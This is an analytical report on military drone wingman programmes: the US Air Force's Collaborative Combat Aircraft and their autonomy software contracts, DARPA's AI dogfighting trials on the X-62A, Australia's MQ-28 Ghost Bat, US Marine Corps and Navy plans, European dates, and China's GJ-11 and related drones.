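A common standard is appealing because it reduces the number of connections engineers have to build. Increment 1 has two aircraft, and six companies may supply software for them. Connecting each program to each aircraft separately would take up to 12 connections. With the standard, each aircraft and each program has to be adapted only once, for a total of eight. If later increments added three more aircraft, the totals would be 30 without the standard and 11 with it. Each program still needs testing on every aircraft it flies, since aircraft turn,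 climb and burn fuel differently.

In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had put A-GRA on both prototypes, with Collins's software on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44A. U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) describes both vendors as having started semi-autonomous flight tests. That was probably premature for Shield AI. According to Particle.news' *Air Force Validates Open-Architecture Autonomy Across CCA Prototypes*, an automated digest, Anduril had installed Shield AI's software but still expected to fly with it "very soon". General Atomics, according to the same digest, reported that Collins's Sidekick flew the YFQ-42A for more than four hours on commands from an operator on the ground.

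Two weeks later, Shield AI reported in *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) that Hivemind had met every test point, including changes to the mission in flight and some "initial operational behaviors", which the company did not list.

Helfrich concluded that the Air Force is not locked into a single vendor. The YFQ-44A is good evidence for this, because it has flown with both Anduril's software and Shield AI's. The evidence that one vendor's software can move between aircraft is weaker. In February, Collins's software flew only on the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI's only on Anduril's. The Air Force wants one main supplier for Increment 1, which includes both aircraft, so the winner's software will have to run on an aircraft it did not fly on in those trials.

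The Marine Corps, the Navy and Special Operations Command have agreed to share a baseline with the Air Force for autonomy, A-GRA and the datalink, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026).

### The June 2026 software contracts

The Air Force gave six-year software contracts to Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI, and can buy licences from any of them during that time. All six must follow A-GRA.

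Only Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received awards for the first of two six-month competitive phases. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*, Helfrich told reporters that each company would use the phase to get as close as it could to the criteria for initial operational capability. The first phase ends in mid-December 2026, six months after the award on 17 June. The Air Force will then keep one or two of the companies for the second phase, so only one could remain well before the formal choice in summer 2027.

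Shield AI (2026) describes its share of the work as building combat behaviours for multiple autonomous aircraft acting together under human supervision, with a lighter workload for the operator.

The Air Force pays a vendor its full licence fee only if the software gives airmen a combat capability they need, and it bases the payment partly on operators' feedback and the software's performance in combat. This gives vendors a reason to keep improving their software after they win a contract. However, no FQ-42A or FQ-44A has flown in combat, so the first judgements will have to rest on exercises and operators' opinions. Operators may favour software that is easy to use over software that would hold up in a war, because they can see how easy it is to use every day.

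Anduril builds one of the aircraft and is competing to supply the software for both. If it wins, General Atomics will have to fit a rival's software to its own aircraft and share enough test data to make it work. A-GRA reduces how much private information the companies have to share, but they would still compete for each new batch of aircraft.

The Air Force may not keep the software it chooses in 2027. Helfrich said it plans a large fly-off at the three-year point, around mid-2029, to compare what all the vendors then offer and decide whether to switch. The software for giving the aircraft orders is also unsettled, because the Air Force is running a separate competition for command and control.

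### Aircraft before software

Ordering the aircraft first makes sense if they take longer to produce than the software. A factory needs years to reach full production, and squadrons can learn to move, fuel and repair their drones before the final software arrives.

A count of delivered aircraft will overstate readiness, because a squadron could have all its FQ-44As, which would count as fielding, and still lack software that meets the Air Force's standard for initial operational capability. Helfrich spoke of meeting the criteria "as best they can," which suggests that he does not expect the vendors to meet them all in the first six months.

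A software delay matters more the faster the aircraft are built. The Air Force's own statements don't give a yearly production rate, but Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft From Concept to Combat Readiness* (2026) reports a new CCA production line that could build 150 aircraft a year. At that rate, each month's delay would leave about a dozen more aircraft waiting for software. Output in 2027 will be far lower, so a delay of a few months would have little effect then, but a much larger one in 2030.

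If the winning software needs more computing power than the early aircraft carry, or a sensor in a different place, mechanics would have to modify aircraft that squadrons already own. Changing software could also disrupt tactics, because pilots who have spent a year learning how one program responds to orders may find that its replacement turns earlier, reports less or asks for approval at a different moment. A-GRA can standardise how the software connects to the aircraft, but pilots also need the drone to behave predictably.

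### Air Combat Evolution and the X-62A

Much of the groundwork for this software came from Air Combat Evolution, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The programme used dogfights, in which fighters manoeuvre against each other within sight, to test whether pilots could trust AI in the air. DARPA started with dogfighting because pilots learn it before harder missions.

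The first stage, the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, took place in simulation. Eight finalists entered programs that fought one-on-one. Some programs followed rules written by engineers, and others used machine learning. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by one of the finalist teams, describes practice fights against DARPA's own programs, other finalists and expert human pilots. The team's program learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, over a very large number of simulated fights. Heron Systems won the trials, and Shield AI bought the company in 2021.

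DARPA and the Air Force then moved to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate how other aircraft handle. In December 2022 AI programs flew it 12 times. According to CSIAC's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet*, the programs practised fights beyond visual range on some flights and dogfights on others, always against simulated opponents.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The crews began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and ended with the two jets flying nose to nose, as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. That speed is probably the rate at which they were closing, which would put them little more than a second apart.

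Several safeguards made this possible. Two pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch off the AI at any time. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that they never had to during the dogfights. The jet also had software limits, which TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* calls "safety trips". These kept the AI within safe speeds and turns, kept it away from the ground and other aircraft, and restricted its use of weapons.

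Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the Air Force's test pilot school, said crews could load changes while the jet waited to take off and switch between versions of an AI program in the air. That is some of the best evidence for the Air Force's belief that it can improve CCA software quickly after buying the aircraft.

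The programme's main published measure was safety. The AI broke none of the training rules that keep human pilots from hurting each other in practice fights, and Valpiani defined trust as achieving the aim of the fight while following those rules. During flights in L-29 jet trainers, the researchers also used sensors to record pilots' physical responses, looking for signs of whether the pilots trusted an AI to handle the dogfight while they managed the wider battle (DARPA, 2023).

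Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials refused to say who won, citing national security. But Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said that gaps remained between simulation and real flight. In the same month Tseng told TWZ that Shield AI's fighter pilot program wins 99.9% of its engagements. That figure is weak evidence of how the program would perform in combat without details of the opponents, the rules and the share of fights that took place in simulation.

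The fights were also more orderly than real combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper from an Air Force test unit, notes that the X-62A's tests involved no real-world sensors, jamming or uncooperative opponents. The other F-16 therefore presumably shared its position with the AI, which an enemy would not do.

Valpiani said in 2024 that neither military nor civil regulators had a way to certify machine learning for software that an aircraft needs to stay in the air. Engineers can check a program of written rules line by line, but they cannot fully explain why a learned program produces a particular turn. One workaround is to keep learned software in the mission layer and let conventional flight control reject dangerous commands, much as the X-62A's safety trips did. The Air Force has not published how much of the CCA software is learned.

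In May 2024 Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the AI-flown jet as it chased a piloted aircraft at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The ride was a show of confidence, but the follow-on research matters more. The Air Force began converting six more F-16s into test jets under a project called VENOM, to test several aircraft cooperating. DARPA's AI Reinforcements programme addresses fights between groups of aircraft that have only partial and uncertain information about each other, the difficulty the X-62A avoided.

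### What the software has done in the air

*USAF Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials* (Bailey, 2026) reports that YFQ-44 drones from the CCA programme flew alongside crewed fighters in a summer 2026 exercise at Creech Air Force Base, in what the Air Force called a realistic operational environment. But during that summer's first flights with fighters, the drones did not take orders from the fighters, a harder task than flying alongside them.

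That changed in early October. According to D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, an F-22 pilot gave a single YFQ-44A high-level orders, and its software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. With only one drone, the flight did not test how much harder it is to direct four. In November, Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported that Hivemind had flown CCAs in a multi-aircraft formation for the first time and carried out beyond-visual-range combat tactics.

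| Task | Best public evidence | Real or simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi, take off, fly a planned route and land | YFQ-44A, from October 2025 | Real |
| Obey a ground operator for hours | YFQ-42A with Sidekick, February 2026 | Real |
| Obey a fighter pilot | F-22 with one YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Real flight, simulated combat tasks |
| Fly in formation with other CCAs | Hivemind, November 2026 | Real |
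| Defend an area of airspace | Two Navy BQM-177As, December 2025 | Real drones, simulated F/A-18 in command |
| Fire a missile on a person's order | Both CCAs, July and November 2026 | Real launch, digital target |
| Dogfight a piloted jet | X-62A, September 2023 | Real, with safety pilots and an F-16 that followed training rules |
| Survive against modern air defences | Anduril's simulations of the FQ-44A | Simulated |
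| Find and attack an enemy aircraft that is hiding | No public test by either CCA | None |
| Keep working while an enemy jams the link | No public test by either CCA | None |

The claim about survival comes from Mark Shushnar of Anduril, who told reporters that thousands of simulations had shown the FQ-44A would excel in a high-end fight. Those results depend on how accurately the simulations model the enemy, and outsiders cannot inspect Anduril's model.

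The gap in handling jamming may close first. L3Harris (2026) announced in March what it called a breakthrough in autonomous electronic warfare with Shield AI. The announcement does not show that an FQ-42A or FQ-44A can hold its patrol line and report while an enemy tries to stop it.

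## The MQ-28, the MQ-58 and other allied and naval wingmen

Australia was flight-testing a wingman more than three years before the US Air Force chose companies to build its own. Boeing's Australian subsidiary developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat with the Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF), and the drone has destroyed a real target with a missile. But Australia has ordered only 18 Ghost Bats, far fewer than the CCAs the US Air Force plans to buy. The US Marine Corps, the US Navy and several European countries also want wingmen, but all are at an earlier stage.

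### From first flight to first missile

Boeing began the MQ-28 Ghost Bat project in 2017, and the aircraft first flew in February 2021. Ghost Bats have since made more than 150 flights, according to Particle News' *Boeing Validates MQ-28 Ghost Bat Stealth in RCS Tests*.

In its main trials, the Ghost Bat was controlled from an E-7A Wedgetail, an airliner with a large radar on its back, whose crew track distant aircraft and direct fighters towards them. In June 2025, one operator aboard an E-7A controlled two Ghost Bats on a mission against an airborne target, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025). This is good evidence that the Ghost Bat has reached the second rung of the ladder, flight with a piloted aircraft. It is easier than the American arrangement, though, because the E-7A operator does not also have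 to fly an aircraft. The E-7A is also large and easy to detect, so in a war it would have to stay well back and rely on a long radio link to the drones.

The missile shot took place at the Woomera range in South Australia on 8 December 2025, a day before the government and Boeing announced it (Kadidal, 2025, *Australia announces new funding for MQ-28A after live-fire test*). In Boeing's (2025) account, the Ghost Bat, an E-7A and an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter took off from separate places. Once they were airborne, an operator on the E-7A took charge of the drone. The Super Hornet flew in formation with it, found and tracked the target, and shared the track with the other two aircraft. The Ghost Bat then adjusted its position, received permission from the E-7A and fired an AIM-120. The missile destroyed a Phoenix, an Australian-made jet target drone.

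The E-7A crew, not the fighter pilot flying beside the drone, therefore authorised the shot. Boeing calls the event an "autonomous weapon engagement", but the aircraft was semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition.

The test is stronger evidence than the American shots at digital targets because its target was real. Three aircraft shared a track accurate enough for the missile to hit the target. The Super Hornet found it, so the test did not show that a Ghost Bat can find an enemy by itself. Boeing's account gives no distances, so it is unclear how far back the Super Hornet could have stayed.

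Turkey's Kizilelma is the other drone to have hit a jet target. Its maker, Baykar, said it tracked the target with its own radar. If so, the Turkish test relied more on the drone's own sensors than the Australian one, which relied more on links between aircraft. Boeing's claim to be first covers only the AIM-120, so the Kizilelma's hit with a Turkish missile doesn't contradict it.

Wing Commander Phillip Parsons, who commanded the detachment, told the Australian Department of Defence (2025) that his team went from idea to missile shot in nine months. Boeing says its own part took less than eight. Both are fast, but the team started with an aircraft that had been flying for four years and a missile that Super Hornets already carry. It also had help from the US Navy, the US Air Force and Raytheon, which makes the missile, the AIM-120. The ground crew still had to invent procedures. Sergeant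 James Howitt, who helped load the missile, said the Ghost Bat sits much lower than a Super Hornet, so they needed a new way to lift the weapon into place, and they had no pilot in a cockpit to run through checks with.

### Eighteen aircraft and a date of 2028

Boeing builds the Ghost Bat in successive versions called blocks. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon*, count 18 aircraft under contract: eight Block 1 test aircraft, nine operational Block 2s, and one Block 3. Australia ordered three Block 2s in February 2024. It announced an order for the other six and the Block 3 the day after the missile shot.

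Boeing (2025) reports that the contract for that second order of seven aircraft is worth A$754 million. The Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025) gives a larger figure of about A$1.4 billion for the government's investment in the wider effort to turn the Ghost Bat into an operational weapon.

The A$754 million contract for seven aircraft averages about A$108 million (US$76 million) each, though this is not a unit price because the contract also covers development and support. The average is still far above Australia's goal, which is a tenth of the cost of a crewed combat aircraft, according to *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (Arthur, 2026). A tenth of the cost of an F-35 would be roughly US$9 million. Boeing believes it can reach the goal, but an order for seven aircraft is too small to show whether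 it can.

The official date for the MQ-28 is 2028, but sources differ on what is due by then, and none of the milestones they describe amounts to initial operational capability. Boeing's contract is to "support the development of an operational capability by 2028". Arthur writes that the RAAF is on a path to ten operational Ghost Bats by then. That total must include the single Block 3, which the government calls a prototype, so nine may be more accurate. Aviation Week's *Boeing Touts MQ-28 Maturity As CCA Market Develops* reports only that Boeing expects the operational version to be flying for the RAAF by 2028.

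The schedule is tight even for the looser meanings. In February 2026 the first Block 2 was still in ground tests, and Boeing's new factory in Toowoomba, Queensland, should begin work in 2027. The contract runs for three years from December 2025, so the last aircraft could arrive at the end of 2028. It seems plausible that an ordinary RAAF unit will have a few Ghost Bats during 2028, but much less likely that ten will be ready for war by then.

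The aircraft that arrive by then will also lack an internal weapons bay, the design's most useful improvement. Block 2 has space for one but carries its missiles externally. Boeing reports that radar tests confirmed the Ghost Bat's stealth, but external missiles would reduce it. Block 3 adds the bay and longer wings, which hold 30% more fuel. Arthur gives its internal load as one AIM-120 or two small bombs, while Newdick and Rogoway give two missiles or four bombs, perhaps because Arthur's figure is for a single bay. Glen Ferguson, who runs the MQ-28 programme at Boeing, told Aviation Week that the RAAF could have bays fitted to its Block 2s later.

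Australia wants far more than 18 aircraft. Pat Conroy, the minister for defence industry, wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft. The RAAF has roughly 100 crewed combat aircraft, so it would need about 300 drones. In April 2026 the Australian Department of Defence (2026) set aside up to A$8.1 billion for uncrewed aircraft in its ten-year investment plan. Spread over 300 drones, that comes to A$27 million each, about twice the Ghost Bat's target price and a quarter of the average per aircraft under the current contract. The money must also cover other types of drone, so the plan works only if Boeing gets close to its target price or many of the 300 are cheaper models.

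### The Pacific exercise and the bomb test

In June 2026 a Ghost Bat went to Rota, an island in the US territory of the Northern Marianas in the western Pacific, for Valiant Shield. The United States holds this multinational exercise every two years. Pacific Air Forces' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* lists attacking enemy aircraft and defending against them among the planned missions. The US Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit ran the American side of the trial.

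The MQ-28's best-known flight was with an F-15EX, the US Air Force's newest version of the F-15. King, in *F-15EX returns to Pacific*, reports that a test squadron had brought its F-15EX to Kadena Air Base in Japan and that the two aircraft met over the Philippine Sea. Only the fighter came from Japan, though accounts often connect the training with that country. Photographs show the pair flying together, but D'Urso (2026), in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*, found it unclear whether the F-15EX crew ever controlled the drone.

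The exercise probably taught the Air Force more about logistics. The Ghost Bat took part in a proof-of-concept operation for a forward arming and refuelling point, a temporary site where aircraft take on fuel and weapons. Air forces in the Pacific want to scatter aircraft among many small airfields so that a missile salvo can't destroy them all at once, and a drone that needs a large, well-equipped base would be of little use for that. Boeing (2026) calls the Ghost Bat the first CCA "deployed" to a multinational, joint operational exercise, but it was deployed only in the weakest sense, since it was a test model that went home afterwards.

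The Ghost Bat's second weapon test became public on 1 December 2026, when Newdick and Rogoway reported that the drone had dropped a Small Diameter Bomb at the US Navy's Point Mugu range in California. Boeing has not given the date of the test. The drone flew itself to a release point, choosing a route to limit its exposure to simulated air defences, and a Boeing operator on the ground then authorised the drop. The bomb was inert, and Boeing did not disclose the type of target or the release conditions, so the test is evidence that the aircraft can carry and release the weapon, but not that it can hit a defended target.

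Ferguson told Aviation Week before the Singapore Airshow in February 2026 that the MQ-28 was the most mature CCA in the world "by a very long way". He had a good case then, because neither American aircraft had fired a missile or won a production order. Both have since done so. The MQ-28 still has the better weapons record, but General Atomics and Anduril have far larger orders and are already building the aircraft.

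### The Marine Corps and the Valkyrie

The US Marine Corps has chosen an older design, the Valkyrie, from the American drone maker Kratos. The experimental model is the XQ-58, and the version for military service is the MQ-58. According to Defense.info's *An Update on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026), the Marines gave a team of Northrop Grumman and Kratos a contract to begin developing the first increment of their wingman program, and they aim to field a capability around 2030.

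Kratos designed the original Valkyrie to take off from a rail with rocket boosters and to land by parachute. That suits the Marines, who plan to fight from small islands where a runway may be short, damaged or missing. After a parachute landing, though, a crew must collect the aircraft and prepare it before it can fly again. Kratos has also developed a version with wheels.

The Valkyrie has a longer test record than either Air Force CCA. It first flew in 2019, and Newdick and Rogoway note that one has released a loitering munition, a small drone that can circle an area before it attacks. That puts it on the third rung, weapon release in a test, although dropping a drone from a bay is a smaller achievement than hitting another aircraft with a missile. The Air Force still flies XQ-58 Valkyries for CCA research at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida.

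The Marines' contract is for development, so it doesn't reach the fourth rung. The work covers command and control, electronic warfare, onboard computers and datalinks, which suggests that the Marines consider the airframe largely settled and the equipment inside it unfinished. They plan to give each increment to operational units for training even while its capabilities are basic, so an ordinary squadron could receive Valkyries well before it could use them in a war.

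### The Navy's harder problem

The US Navy also aims for around 2030, but it has much further to go. Defense.info describes the Navy's wingman as an aircraft that could operate from, or at least alongside, aircraft carriers and team with F/A-18s, F-35Cs and future fighters. Boeing is one of several companies with Navy contracts for early designs, according to Aviation Week. The Navy has not chosen a design, and TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Now Flying Over The Pacific From U.S. Navy Base* describes its plans as "still-evolving".

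The Air Force's record is a rough guide to what 2030 would require. The YFQ-42A first flew 16 months after the Air Force selected it and got a production contract 10 months later. If the Navy chose a builder in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, its aircraft would fly in May 2028 and get a production contract in March 2029. That would leave about a year to deliver the first aircraft and train a unit.

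A carrier aircraft is also harder to build. A catapult launches it and a cable stops it within a few hundred feet on landing, so its airframe and landing gear have to be stronger and heavier. A carrier drone must also land on a moving deck and then taxi among people and parked aircraft. The Navy could avoid much of this by basing its first wingmen on land, but it could then use them only within range of a friendly airfield.

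In the meantime, the Navy has sent a test squadron to Australia to work on that country's MQ-28, and the flights from Point Mugu take place under an agreement between the two countries. This work gives American crews experience with a wingman years before they have their own, but it doesn't commit the Navy to buying the aircraft, which Boeing did not design for carriers.

### Europe's dates

On 23 April 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced that it and the Dutch defence ministry had formalised a partnership to acquire prototype CCAs. The Netherlands flies F-35s, so it has a use for an American wingman. Prototypes let a small air force test how drones would work with its pilots, bases and airspace rules without committing to a fleet. The announcement gave no date for an operational Dutch unit.

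In October 2024 France's defence ministry announced a stealthy combat drone that is due to enter service from 2033 and fly with the next major version of the Rafale fighter. That is five years after Australia's date, partly because France wants a new design from its own industry and has tied the drone to the fighter's upgrade.

The date most often given for Germany, 2029, comes from Airbus, which is selling the aircraft. In July 2025 it said it aimed to have Valkyries with its own mission software ready for the German air force by then. Boeing plans to sell the competing Ghost Bat in Europe with Rheinmetall, a German arms company. The Ghost Bat has an advantage there because Boeing Australia designed the airframe without American input, which kept it outside US arms export rules. Boeing has since added some controlled American equipment, mostly for communications and weapons, but Ferguson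 says engineers can remove it for export customers.

The Royal Air Force announced in May 2025 that a drone called StormShroud was entering service to jam enemy radars for its fighters, which appears to put Britain ahead of the others. StormShroud does only part of a wingman's job, though, because it is a small propeller aircraft that cannot keep up with a jet or carry missiles.

| Aircraft | Highest rung reached | Date | What the date refers to |
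|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Australia) | 4. Production contract | 2028 | An operational capability, not a declared IOC |
| MQ-58 Valkyrie (US Marine Corps) | 3. Weapon release, by the experimental XQ-58 | Around 2030 | Fielding |
| US Navy CCA | None: early designs only | Around 2030 | Fielding |
| French drone for the Rafale | None: in development | 2033 | Entry into service |

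## China's uncrewed wingmen

China has publicly displayed at least half a dozen types of uncrewed combat jet since 2019, and state media report that one of them, the GJ-11 stealth drone, is already in service. If so, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, fielded a stealthy combat drone before the US Air Force fielded either of its CCAs. But China publishes no budget lines, purchase numbers or dates for initial operational capability for these aircraft, so outsiders rely on parades, state television, satellite images and the remarks of Chinese commentators.

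### The GJ-11's public record

The GJ-11 (GJ is short for the Chinese word for attack) is a flying wing, a shape with no tail and little separate body, which helps it avoid radar. It grew out of a prototype called Sharp Sword that first flew in 2013. *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026), an article in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, reports, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, that the aircraft has its air intake on top, carries all its weapons in a belly bay, and has missions that include air strikes and attacks on air defences. In Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026), the Chinese commentator Zhang Xuefeng estimates that it weighs over ten tons at take-off and has a wingspan at least as wide as some light fighters'.

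| Date | What outsiders saw | What it establishes about service with a unit |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | A GJ-11 on a truck in Beijing's National Day parade | Nothing, since a truck can carry a mock-up |
| 2021 | A GJ-11 at the Zhuhai air show with two bays open, each holding several guided bombs | Nothing directly, though the design has room for weapons |
| Late summer 2025 | GJ-11s in satellite images of Shigatse, an airfield in Tibet | The aircraft had left the test centres, but not who was flying them |
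| November 2025 | An air force film of a GJ-11 flying with a J-20 and a J-16D | An official claim of entry into service |
| November 2026 | Television footage of two named operators and a report of a live-fire hit | The air force is training crews for the type, if the account is accurate |

The satellite images are the only item in the table that Chinese editors did not choose. Earlier images had shown flying-wing drones at Malan, a base in Xinjiang that the PLA uses for drone trials. The newer ones show GJ-11s at Shigatse, an operational airfield near the Indian border. Their presence there may mean that the aircraft is closer to ordinary service, or they may be there for high-altitude tests. Shigatse is about 3,800 metres above sea level, where thin air weakens engines and lengthens take-offs, and crews often test new aircraft in such places. Images of a few parked drones don't show which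 explanation is right.

The film of November 2025 marked the air force's 76th anniversary. Global Times treats it as the announcement that the GJ-11 had entered service, six years after the first parade. The three aircraft in the film would make a sensible group for breaking through air defences. The J-16D, a fighter equipped for electronic warfare, would jam the radars. The J-20, China's main stealth fighter, would deal with enemy fighters while the GJ-11 bombed targets on the ground. The film shows that the aircraft can fly close together, but it doesn't show any of them doing those jobs.

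A year later CCTV introduced two drone operators, Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting, who had finished their conversion training in five months. They and their colleagues hit the target with the first shot during the GJ-11's first live-fire strike. Newdick (2026) reported the strike in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*, alongside new footage that Beijing was using to advertise the drone's teamwork with J-16 and J-20 fighters. Zhang went further and argued that the GJ-11 achieved combat capability when its munitions struck.

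One hit is limited evidence. CCTV's account, as Global Times relays it, omits the date, range and weapon, and whether the target was moving or defended. State television would also be unlikely to broadcast a first-round miss. If the account is true, the GJ-11 has hit a physical target, which neither American CCA had done by the start of December 2026. The comparison is loose because the American aircraft were firing air-to-air missiles, while the GJ-11 attacks targets on the ground and at sea.

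The strike is undated. If it came after November 2025, the air force declared the drone in service before the drone had released a live weapon. That would be consistent with fielding, as this report uses the word, but hard to reconcile with IOC.

### Who gives the drone its orders

A wingman takes direction from a piloted aircraft, but in the most detailed description of how the GJ-11 works in practice, from CCTV, operators control the whole flight from a command cabin. They send instructions to manage the aircraft's attitude (the way it is pointing and tilting). Training sessions in the cabin typically last more than six hours. The PLA can load the cabin onto a transport aircraft and fly it to the front.

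That sounds much more like a remote crew flying an American Reaper than an F-22 pilot giving an FQ-44A a patrol line. If the operators do adjust the aircraft's attitude, they are doing flight control work that mission autonomy is supposed to relieve them of. But a television script is an unreliable source on software, and the phrase may just be loosely worded.

In the 2025 film, a ground crew may therefore have steered the GJ-11 into formation, the drone may have flown a preloaded route, or someone in one of the fighters may have directed it. The footage would look nearly the same in each case. CCTV announced that the air force had entered "a new model of manned-unmanned cooperative operations", but it described the loyal wingman role in the future tense, saying that the GJ-11 *will become* the most effective wingman for China's main combat aircraft.

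Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator whom the Global Times often quotes, judged on 9 November 2026 that the GJ-11 had likely achieved combat capability. A week later he told the paper that crewed and uncrewed aircraft may work together in two ways. In one, a crewed aircraft controls drones that attack, scout or guide weapons towards distant targets. In the other, drones with highly advanced AI accompany fighters into air combat as genuine wingmen. He said these drones were still under development and "not yet a reality". Song has no obvious reason to play down Chinese progress in a Party newspaper, so this remark is more telling than most praise of that progress.

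For the first kind of teamwork, foreign analysts usually point to the J-20S, the two-seat version of the J-20. Photographs of it appeared in 2021, and it flew over Beijing in the parade of September 2025. The single-seat J-20 is already in service, and a second cockpit adds weight and leaves less room for fuel, so the PLA must have a job in mind for the second crew member. That job is most likely directing drones, because a pilot in a fight may not have the attention to spare. But the second crew member could also run jamming equipment or coordinate a large strike, and the J-16D in the film has two seats as well.

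An F-22 pilot flying alone directed a YFQ-44A in October 2026, so a drone with capable mission autonomy can operate with only part of one person's attention. The J-20S's second seat may mean that China wants one aircraft to control many drones at once, that its drones need closer supervision, or both, so the seat alone doesn't show how good the software is.

### The naval version

The GJ-21 is a version of the GJ-11 for ships. On 30 October 2026, the state news agency Xinhua published *China's first shipborne stealth reconnaissance-strike integrated drone completes first takeoff, landing* (2026), a one-sentence report in which "a navy source" said the GJ-21 had recently taken off from and landed on the Sichuan. The Sichuan is the first of the Type 076 amphibious assault ships, which carry helicopters and landing forces. It displaces more than 40,000 tons and has an electromagnetic catapult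 and arresting gear like an aircraft carrier's, according to MarineLink's *Chinese Stealth Drone Successfully Takes Off, Lands on Amphibious Assault Ship* (2026).

Within hours, Guo and Liu (2026) went further, calling the drone "operational" in a Global Times headline, *China's GJ-21, world's first operational large armed reconnaissance stealth UAV*. The expert in their article called the trial a global first that brought the PLA closer to an era of drone carriers. Western specialists were more careful. Satam (2026), in *China Claims GJ-21 Naval UCAV has Flown from Type 076 Sichuan LHD*, and Trevithick (2026), in *Stealthy GJ-21 Drone Has Launched And Recovered From Type 076 Amphibious Assault*, both attributed the flight to Chinese sources in their headlines. Trevithick added that signs of preparation had been building for more than a year, so the event itself is believable.

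The trial probably happened, but outsiders do not know how many attempts it took, how rough the sea was or how much the crew intervened. A week after its earlier report, Global Times returned to the subject in *Experts highlight role of automated assistance system in GJ-21 stealth drone’s takeoff* (2026), which it illustrated with a simulated animation of the drone aboard the ship.

American experience shows that a drone can land on a carrier and still be far from service. In July 2013 the X-47B, a stealthy flying-wing drone that Northrop Grumman built for the US Navy, landed on the aircraft carrier George H.W. Bush. The Navy never put the drone into service, and 13 years later it still had not chosen a design for a carrier-based wingman. China may well be more determined. It has made an expensive commitment to fixed-wing drones by building a ship with a catapult, which its landing forces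 do not need for helicopters.

Song takes the naval version as proof that the air force's GJ-11 is technically mature. That is reasonable for the airframe, since a navy is unlikely to adapt one that flies badly. It is a weaker argument for everything else, because engineers can strengthen a drone for catapult launches before its mission software is finished. Zhang praised the GJ-21 as a cheap, reusable way to deliver small glide bombs. That is a bomber's job, and the trial did not test flying beside a fighter.

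### The parade of September 2025 and the FH-97

On 3 September 2025, China displayed drones on trucks at a Beijing parade marking the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War. Liang (2026) reports in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* that the formation included armed reconnaissance drones, wingman drones, "air superiority" drones and shipborne uncrewed helicopters, all new to the public. Air superiority drones are meant to fight other aircraft themselves, and the largest of these looked to foreign observers about the size of a crewed fighter, which is bigger than any American CCA.

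The drones' roles come from state media and are hard to infer from their shapes, as became clear in December 2026, when CCTV filmed two stealth drones arriving for the Zhuhai air show. One, which had been in the parade, has a V-shaped tail, a compromise between stealth and ease of control, and an intake on top that leaves space inside for a weapons bay or sensors. CCTV's footage suggests that it could be a loyal wingman. Fifteen months after the parade, China still had not announced its name.

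The other was new, and Fu Qianshao, a Chinese military commentator, discussed on television what it might be without reaching a conclusion. It looked rather like a wingman, but he could see no weapons bay, and missiles under the wings would spoil its stealth. It might be a reconnaissance drone, but it had no visible windows for cameras. It might even be a stealthy target for other aircraft to practise against. Aviation Week's *China Unveils Fighter Concept For Crewed, Uncrewed Operations* (2026) reports that China showed two collaborative combat aircraft at Zhuhai, presumably this pair, so one source may count an aircraft as a wingman when another cannot identify it. Anyone who counts Chinese wingman types from photographs faces this problem with every aircraft.

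The FH-97 family has names and a stated purpose but less official backing. Its maker, Feihong, belongs to the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state-owned space and missile group. Feihong showed the FH-97 at Zhuhai in 2021, and observers immediately remarked on its resemblance to the American Valkyrie. In 2022 the company presented the FH-97A as a loyal wingman. Feihong says it flies ahead of a fighter, providing extra sensors and carrying additional missiles.

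That description of a wingman's purpose is fair, but it would fit any wingman and came from a company with a product to sell. Neither version of the FH-97 has a known PLA order. The aircraft's resemblance to the Valkyrie is also weak evidence of similar capability. Engineers can copy an outline from photographs, but the Valkyrie's value to the Marine Corps lies in flight tests since 2019 and in electronics still in development. The FH-97 is best seen as evidence that Chinese industry understood the wingman concept early and wanted the air force to buy one.

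### Fighters that fly with or without a pilot

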